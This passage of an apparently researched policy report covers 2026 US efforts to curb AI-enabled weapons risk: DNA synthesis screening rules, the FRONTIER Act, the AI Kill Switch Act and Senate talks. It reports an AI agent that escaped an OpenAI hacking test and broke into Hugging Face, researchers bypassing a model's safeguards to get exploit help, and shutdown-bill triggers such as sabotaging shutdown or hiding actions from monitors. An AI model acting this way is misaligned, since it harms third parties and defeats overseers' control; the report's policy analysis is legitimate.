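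A later House bill, H.R. 10197, would set binding rules. Members of both parties introduced it on August 31, 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). S. 3741 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, and neither bill had become law by mid-November.

### The open letter

On June 3, 2026, scientists, executives and former officials published a letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for gene synthesis before the session ended. The signers included the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Twist Bioscience, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

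Some of the letter's other signers rarely agree with one another. They include Tristan Harris, who had warned senators about a Meta model in 2023; Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer; Dean Ball, who had called Hawley and Blumenthal's bill a "veto point" on AI; and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

The signers could agree partly because the letter made few claims about AI. It called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and stated that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI." They still argued that fast progress made a law urgent, since AI models already outperformed virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields.

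The AI companies also had little to lose by supporting the request, since the new duty would fall on other firms and might reduce the harm that AI products could do. That doesn't make their support insincere. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in the same month that frontier developers be required to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. But by signing the letter, the companies showed support for rules on DNA sellers, not rules on AI.

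### The White House policy of November 2026

Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to replace the screening framework, but they took a year and a half. The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy in detail.

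Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order above a minimum length with NIST-approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that approved screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers itself instead of letting them attest to their own compliance.

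A violator can lose its grants immediately and stay ineligible for federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

| | White House policy | Cotton and Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Everyone in the United States |
| Sellers covered | Those that want federally funded customers | All that sell to people in the United States |
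| Records of orders | At least eight years | No express rule |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding | Damages of up to $750,000 and court orders |
| Duty on AI developers as such | None | None |
| Who can undo it | A future administration | Congress |

A privately funded company or an individual buyer can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NIST's duties under the policy also depend on available funds.

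Scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations, according to a Chinese summary of the magazine's report (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the rules still left room for a determined buyer to spread orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it.

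The policy treats AI developers like any other laboratory. An AI company that took a federal life sciences grant and ordered DNA would have to use a certified supplier, but the policy would not require any testing of its models. A separate White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research makes a similar distinction, according to the Congressional Research Service. It applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous organism based on computer work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of new biological models, unless a foreign country or other entity of concern takes part.

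### What screening can and cannot do

Screening works the same way whether a buyer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctoral supervisor, so Congress can require it without first settling how much AI models help people make biological weapons. Screening also works against people who use open models without safeguards. Regulators would oversee a fairly small industry whose leading firms already do most of what the law would require. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards without a treaty because American customers are valuable to them.

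DNA screening leaves large gaps, however. It offers no protection against chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or against an AI agent that breaks into a computer network. Gronvall pointed out that even within biology, scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, much as Clarke and Pallone had.

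Customer checks are also weakest against people with good credentials. The working scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 report had laboratories and institutional backing, and an insider at a respected institute can look like an ideal customer. AI may also make sequences harder to check. Screening software has often looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI can design a sequence that looks different and has the same function. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test in which every AI agent did better than the median human expert on tasks that included getting designs past screening. NIST's research on what sequences do, which both S. 3741 and the White House policy need, is meant to close this gap, but nobody knows whether it can keep pace with the models.

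Despite these limits, screening would at least stop or delay some careless and poorly connected attackers. But the limits are a reason not to treat a DNA law as a substitute for testing AI models. An AI developer can block a dangerous request before anyone places an order, and a DNA seller may stop an order that the developer's filters failed to prevent. Congress has not required developers to block such requests or sellers to screen orders.

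### The choices before Congress

In a November 16, 2026 review, the Congressional Research Service said Congress could write the new White House policies into law, pass different rules, look at industry's own standards, or leave the matter to the executive branch and monitor its performance. It did not recommend any of these options.

The review also names three Senate bills that, as it describes them, would mainly assign tasks to the government. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards to make biological datasets ready for AI, an aim it shares with section 245 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI research. It addresses weapons risk most directly of the three, because it also includes a proposal to guard against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and other threats. S. 4363 would have the next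 national assessment of biological threats consider engineered organisms and how to modernize the government's powers over them.

Congress has until early January to pass any of these bills. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress. The combined bill would cover every supplier, including American companies' sales abroad, and would have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. In the House, it would probably go back to Energy and Commerce, where the Democrats who objected to the December 2025 hearing will be in the majority.

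## The frontier AI safety bills of 2026

In 2026, several members of Congress also tried to regulate AI developers themselves, which rules for DNA sellers would not do. On July 23, House members introduced two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Both House bills mention CBRN weapons, but their sponsors mostly talked about AI agents that hack.

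### The incidents that moved members

In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found that they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

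In mid-July the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI said it had been measuring its models' hacking ability in an internal test that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. Representative Ted Lieu's office used the phrase "went rogue," which is only partly right. OpenAI lost control of its test and had not told the models to hack another company, but it had told them to hack.

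In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Within about a week, Solender reported, members of Congress had started new bipartisan efforts on AI and revived old ones. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that also planned to work on a federal framework. Solender noted that the parties cooperate most often in crises, and gave the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples. But the president at the time supported all three laws.

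These events explain the attention the House bills received better than their origins. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published six weeks before the Hugging Face announcement. The kill switch bill's text is dated July 13, so Lieu's staff probably began writing it before the hack became public.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4 to get comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. ArcaMax reported that the draft was 269 pages long. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, on subjects including fraud, education, whistleblowers and the energy use of data centers. One of these bills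 would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing office, CAISI, a permanent legal basis. Congress had declined to do this in 2024, when the office was the AI Safety Institute.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

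In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Its sponsors were the same three Republicans and three Democrats who had released the draft.

### Who would have to do what

The bill sorts developers by size, and each larger class has all the duties of the smaller ones.

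| Class of developer | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the government, and regularly report risks from internal use |
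| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

A framework is the company's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these plans. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

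The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its plan, which offers little protection if the plan is bad. The licensed assessor, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization," must judge whether the plan is good enough.

The FRONTIER Act sets an unusual standard for that judgment. It counts risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that killed 10 million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, and the developer could plausibly argue that the model's medical uses would save more lives. A standard of zero risk would be worse, since no capable model could meet it. But nobody knows the probability even to within a factor of 10, so whether a model passes may depend mostly on who makes the estimate.

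The developer would make the first estimate. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, arguing that AI companies have a strong incentive to release risky systems. Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the bill requires no federal test before release, and unlike Romney's, it does not require a developer to notify officials of an upcoming release.

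The compute threshold also becomes less useful as developers need less and less computing power to reach a given capability, a problem MIRI pointed out in Romney's framework. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

### The place of CBRN weapons

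The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" lists three kinds of incident, starting with help with a CBRN or cyber weapon. The list closely follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

California's law refers to "expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons, while the FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and refers to assistance "that is not publicly available." It is unclear whether a developer could excuse its model under the new wording by pointing to another chatbot that gives the same help. A separate exclusion suggests not, because it covers public information only if a similar version is available "from a source other than a foundation model." But the clause on weapons assistance lacks that phrase, so unless Congress adds a sentence to clarify it, a company's lawyers could argue that help from another chatbot counts as publicly available.

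The definition of a frontier model leaves a bigger gap. The model must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so the definition covers a chatbot but not a specialized model trained on DNA sequences. The bill would therefore not cover most of the biological models that Jassi Pannu told the House were neglected, even if one exceeded the compute threshold.

The bill also doesn't say how to test for weapons risk. A company's framework would have to address CBRN weapons because catastrophic risk includes them, but the company would choose the tests unless the under secretary's regulations were more specific.

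### How the Commerce Department could stop a model

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power covers training and internal use as well as release, and applies to frontier developers of every size. The secretary might consider using it if, for example, a licensed assessor concluded that a chatbot already on the market can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen and that its filters fail to prevent this.

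1. The assessor has 72 hours, until March 4, to refer the matter to the secretary.
2. The secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too pressing. On March 6 the secretary issues a provisional order taking the chatbot offline.
3. The company has until March 16 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by April 15, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
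4. The provisional order lapses on April 20 at the latest. To keep the chatbot offline, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The company could challenge the final order in federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years. However, the secretary would usually be using these powers on a model already in public use.

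The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action like the June export controls on Anthropic would be unenforceable if officials took it because of such a risk. This would protect companies from improvised restrictions but also gives a president a reason to dislike the bill.

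### The override of state laws

The June draft would have blocked state regulation of AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the same three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but that bill's preemption clause has no end date.

The clause covers a narrower subject than the draft's. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors had in mind. California might be able to argue that its existing law survives because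 the clause bars only "new" obligations, though the sponsors evidently intended otherwise.

Carson objected that the override would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. Even the simpler duties could leave a gap, because large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and during that year neither California nor the federal government might be able to require one. Carson also feared that states would lose the power to protect patients and consumers from ordinary AI failures. The text gives some support to this concern, since its part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic risks or frontier models.

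The sponsors argue that companies need one clear set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill also combined federal duties on developers, mainly a Democratic aim, with preemption, mainly a Republican one. Without preemption, it might have had fewer Republican sponsors. The failed attempts to put preemption in the defense bill had offered Democrats no such trade.

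### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, who had proposed the ban on autonomous nuclear launches in 2023, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to outsiders, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

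The secretary of homeland security would give the shutdown orders, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could act only after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction;
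- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could slow a system down or suspend some accounts instead of shutting it off. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million.

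CBRN weapons appear in the bill once. When the department updates the definition of the companies and systems the law covers, it must consider whether it needs to include those that could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and CBRN. Helping a user make a weapon is not in itself a trigger. If a terrorist used a chatbot against its developer's wishes and killed 10 people, the secretary might be able to act under the second item, but only after the attack.

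The bill's sponsors presented it as a response to both the Hugging Face hack and the trouble over Anthropic's models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but it fits neither case well. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, and the bill exempts incidents in "structured testing." The department could argue that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, but the bill also covers only systems that a company makes available to others, and one of the models was unreleased. In Anthropic's case, the worry was what people might do with Fable 5's help. No incident on the bill's list appears to have occurred, so the secretary could not have ordered anything.

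The kill switch requirement is sensible and easy to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably turn it off already, and the bill would ensure that it can. The requirement would achieve much less with models whose weights are public, because the developer does not control the copies.

The two House bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law can authorize restrictions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law refers to the Act's section on emergency orders. Lieu's bill does not refer to that section. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company facing a shutdown order from the Department of Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Department had the power to issue it.

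### The Senate talks

In November 2023, Thune, Klobuchar and four other senators had already introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, a general AI safety bill that was not based on weapons risk. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it never reached a floor vote. The bill would have regulated AI by its use, with the strictest rules for systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Developers of those systems would have had to certify compliance with federal testing standards.

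Aides told Roll Call in September that the new bill, which the sponsors had not released, built on that one. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft from Senate negotiators, apparently of the same bill. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. That blocking power would have gone beyond what Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, and would have been striking in a bill that the majority leader and the Commerce chairman were negotiating.

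On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) covered public concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, who was not part of the negotiations. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz added that any markup would have to wait for the session after it.

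Cantwell published her rival framework on October 7. Its six principles cover "catastrophic risks and other AI harms," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). By then, the committee's leading Republican and leading Democrat were pursuing separate plans.

### One danger on a longer list

Weapons risk was no longer the leading argument for regulating AI developers. None of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors mentioned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in the bill's announcement. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, instead cited the AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment." Neither sponsor of the kill switch bill mentioned CBRN weapons in announcing it. A supporter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about extreme risks, predicted that frontier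 systems would soon give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons, but he mentioned cyberattacks first.

The most likely reason is that members could now point to a real event that anyone could understand, an AI agent breaking into a company. In 2023 Amodei had to ask senators to worry about models that did not exist yet, and the later evidence of biological uplift was mixed. Loss of control, which Amodei had described to the Senate as a more distant problem, made the news before any known attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon.

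The FRONTIER Act would do more about weapons risk than anything Congress has enacted. Large developers would have to plan for that risk and submit to audits, and they would face an emergency order if they seriously mishandled it. The sponsors hardly mentioned CBRN weapons in public, but they included them in a binding duty on developers.

### Trump, Johnson and the case for open oversight

On September 14, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax." He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June export controls support that last point, since officials had restricted a model without any new law. They also show a drawback of relying on existing powers, because a rule aimed at foreigners cut off every American user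 too.

Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate." He argued that a moratorium on AI development would end the United States' lead over China, but neither House bill proposed one.

Not all Republicans agreed. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Thune as saying of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me." Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, and Thune was unsure whether his bill would gain support.

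Democrats were divided over preemption, which made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some of them. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

Trahan defended the bill on September 15 at a Washington event where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also spoke. She said it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it," instead of burying it in the national security agencies. The bill would require companies to publish their frameworks and audit summaries, while the tests under Trump's June order are classified.

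Trahan's argument for open oversight is weakest on weapons. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact anything that might endanger public safety or national security, and exempts the assessors' reports to the government from the Freedom of Information Act. A finding that a model could help someone make nerve gas would almost certainly stay secret, and it should. The public would learn that a company had tested for CBRN risks, but probably not much about the results. Commerce would also need help from the agencies she wanted to keep in the background, since they have the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear risks. Open oversight makes more sense for hacking and loss of control, where outside researchers can check a company's account.

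### The White House accord

Two weeks after his "hoax" post, Trump accepted some safeguards, provided they were voluntary. On September 29 he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord's name does not limit it to systems smarter than people.

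The White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

This resembles part of the FRONTIER Act, and it will be in place sooner than any law could be. But no law requires a company to join or stay, and a developer that ignores the accord would not face the bill's fine of $1 million a day. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so companies may have to hire them without knowing exactly what they will check. Members who oppose regulation can argue that a law is unnecessary if the audits go well, while supporters of a law can cite any company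 that breaks its promise as evidence that one is needed.

### After the midterms

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker LegiScan showed no further action as of early September. The House then left for six weeks around the election, and neither committee appears to have taken up the bill since. The kill switch bill also does not appear to have advanced, although Rep. Ted Lieu's office kept urging Congress to pass it in 2026 as AI agents hacked more systems. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz do not appear to have introduced their bill.

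The House bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress acts first. Democrats will control the next House, which improves the chances of a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea Lieu pitched privately to his party's leaders. Democratic control also weakens Johnson's ability to keep AI bills off the floor. A bill that passed the House would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

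## Why weapons risk drew support from both parties

Almost every measure in the table below had sponsors from both parties, but most stalled. None of the weapons measures that became law regulates what AI companies may build or release. The last two rows are AI bills that were not based on weapons risk, included for comparison. Sponsor counts include cosponsors, and "led by" means other members may have joined.

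| Measure | Main argument | Who is bound | Sponsors | Committee | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley framework, 2023 | General AI safety | AI developers | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | None | Published |
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 (House) | Human control of launches | The Pentagon | 21 Democrats, 5 Republicans | House Armed Services | Referred to committee |
| Markey and Budd risk assessment bill, 2023 | AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons | Health department | Led by 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Senate health committee | Committee approved a weaker version inside a larger bill |
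| Romney bill, 2024 | CBRN and cyber threats | AI developers, data centers and hardware sellers | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee |
| Fiscal 2025 defense act, section 1638 | Human control of launches | The Pentagon, with no means of enforcement | Part of the defense bill | Armed services | Law |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1535 | Future AI and its control | Senior defense officials | Part of the defense bill | Armed services | Law |
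| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Many risks, including weapons | AI developers | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee |
| Cotton and Klobuchar bill, 2026 | Misuse of synthetic DNA | DNA sellers | Led by 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee |
| Salinas and McCormick bill (H.R. 3029) | Misuse of synthetic DNA | Federal standards agency | Led by 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | House Science | Passed the House |
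| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Catastrophic risk, including CBRN | AI developers | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | House Energy and Commerce, House Science | Referred to committee |
| Thune and Klobuchar bill, 2023 | General AI safety | Developers and users of high-risk systems | 6 senators from both parties | Senate Commerce | Committee approved it |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Intimate deepfakes | People who post them, and online platforms | Led by 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Senate Commerce | Law |

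### Cosponsors, votes and laws

Bipartisan support for a bill can mean that members of both parties sponsored or cosponsored it, voted for it, or made it law. Weapons-risk proposals do well by the first measure, but so do broader ones. Thune and Klobuchar led a general AI safety bill together, and Ted Lieu has another, the American Leadership in AI Act, which the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, lists as bipartisan with four cosponsors.

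The bills with the strictest requirements for AI developers had few sponsors. Romney's bill had five Senate sponsors. Hawley and Blumenthal's had three, and LegisLetter counted only one of the Commerce Committee's 28 members among its cosponsors. The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors in the 435-member House. The 2023 bill to ban autonomous nuclear launches, which would have restricted only the government, had 26. Members often vote for bills they didn't cosponsor, so having few sponsors doesn't prove that a bill would fail. But nobody knows whether the strictest bills had close to the 60 Senate votes they needed.

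Votes would be better evidence of support from both parties, but there are hardly any. No committee or chamber appears to have voted on a bill that would regulate AI developers mainly because of weapons risk. In 2023, the Senate health committee voted on a large pandemic bill that included a study of AI. The Thune and Klobuchar bill, which would have put duties on developers without relying on weapons risk, won committee approval in July 2024. Romney's bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the FRONTIER Act did not get that far. Thune was the second-ranking Senate Republican at the time, which may have mattered more than the bill's argument.

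The weapons frame seems to have an advantage over general AI safety proposals only in enactment, because the defense acts contain several provisions on nuclear command, biotechnology and future AI. Even that contrast is weaker than it looks, since Congress enacts very few AI bills of any kind and a stalled bill needs no special explanation. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). John Barrasso of Wyoming, then the Senate's second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call that month that he saw no AI proposal ready for a vote.

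### The law on intimate deepfakes

The House passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025. Chow (2025), in *Time*, called it the first major law on harm caused by AI. The act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries," or deepfakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Covered websites and apps had a year to set up a way for victims to report images. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*.

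Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the bill, and it moved quickly. Congress Docket shows that on February 13, four weeks after it was introduced, the Senate took it from the Commerce Committee and passed it by unanimous consent. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

This counts against the view that weapons risk had a unique power to unite the parties on AI. Congress placed a binding duty on private companies, with a deadline measured in hours, and supporters didn't need to invoke terrorism. The harm had already happened to real people, including teenage girls who campaigned for the bill, so senators didn't need to predict from the models of 2023 what those of 2026 could do.

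But the law is weak evidence of what Congress would do about frontier AI, because it binds people who publish images and platforms that host them. A company that trains an image generator has no new duty under it unless it also runs such a platform. Congress often finds it easier to punish a particular misuse than to regulate the tool, and making biological weapons has already been a federal crime for decades.

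The president's support also mattered a great deal. Deseret News (2025) reported that Trump pushed hard for the bill after Melania Trump made it a focus of her "Be Best" initiative, and that House Republican leaders had failed to bring it to the floor the year before. The sponsors made much the same argument in both years. No president has pushed for a frontier AI bill in this way, and in September 2026 Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The lack of such support may hinder the FRONTIER Act more than any weakness in the argument for it.

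### The 99 to 1 vote

Two months after the House passed the Take It Down Act, the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the Republican budget bill. Cruz had tried to save the moratorium through a deal with Marsha Blackburn. The deal would have shortened it from 10 years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted against the amendment.

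Senators voted to strike the AI moratorium for different reasons, and the reasons cited here were not about weapons of mass destruction. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked a provision that put popular internet grants at risk. Blackburn told MeriTalk that the moratorium could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

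The senators agreed less than the tally suggests. Cruz voted to strike a provision he had championed, presumably because he knew it would be struck anyway. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the Senate might have passed a five-year pause, and it would now seem to favor preemption. The vote also created no federal rule, so senators who wanted strict national regulation and senators who wanted none could both vote to leave the states alone.

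Still, the vote against the moratorium may have done more about weapons risk than any of the weapons bills. Less than three months later, California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which created one of the few binding American duties on weapons risk from those models. A moratorium might have made the law unenforceable or put some of the state's federal internet money at risk. The law therefore owes something to senators who were talking about children, musicians and robocalls rather than weapons.

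### A familiar danger with its own route

Members of both parties kept choosing weapons risk as an argument, though it was not the only one that could unite them. One likely reason is that people can easily picture a terrorist with a virus, and the government already employs experts on that threat. Congress also had decades of experience with weapons risk through the Nunn-Lugar program and the rules on dangerous pathogens. Markey and Budd assigned their study to the health department's preparedness office, and Hawley and Blumenthal assigned their testing program to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It would be harder to find a federal laboratory that could test a model for its effect on jobs.

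The July 2023 hearing counts against this explanation. Only Blumenthal took up Amodei's warning, while the other senators asked about subjects such as cloned voices and elections, which they apparently found easier to picture. In 2026, an AI agent's actual break-in at Hugging Face got more attention than a hypothetical pandemic. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, responded to the break-in by asking for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems. Sponsors knew where to send a bill about a familiar danger, but their colleagues still had little reason to act on it.

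Proposals on weapons risk can also go through the armed services committees and into the yearly defense bill, while general AI proposals tend to be split among many committees. The House sent Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act to seven committees, including Agriculture and Ways and Means, and any of them could delay it. His proposed ban on autonomous nuclear launches is the best evidence that the defense route matters. It failed as a separate bill, but a weaker statement on the same subject became law as section 1638 of the defense bill.

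The bills that would bind AI developers went to civilian committees rather than the defense committees because they regulate commercial products, even when their findings cite weapons risk. Sponsors can try to attach such a bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) later, but when the GAIN AI Act, the rule on chip exports, got into the Senate's version that way, negotiators removed it. The defense route mainly helps proposals about what the military builds, buys or studies.

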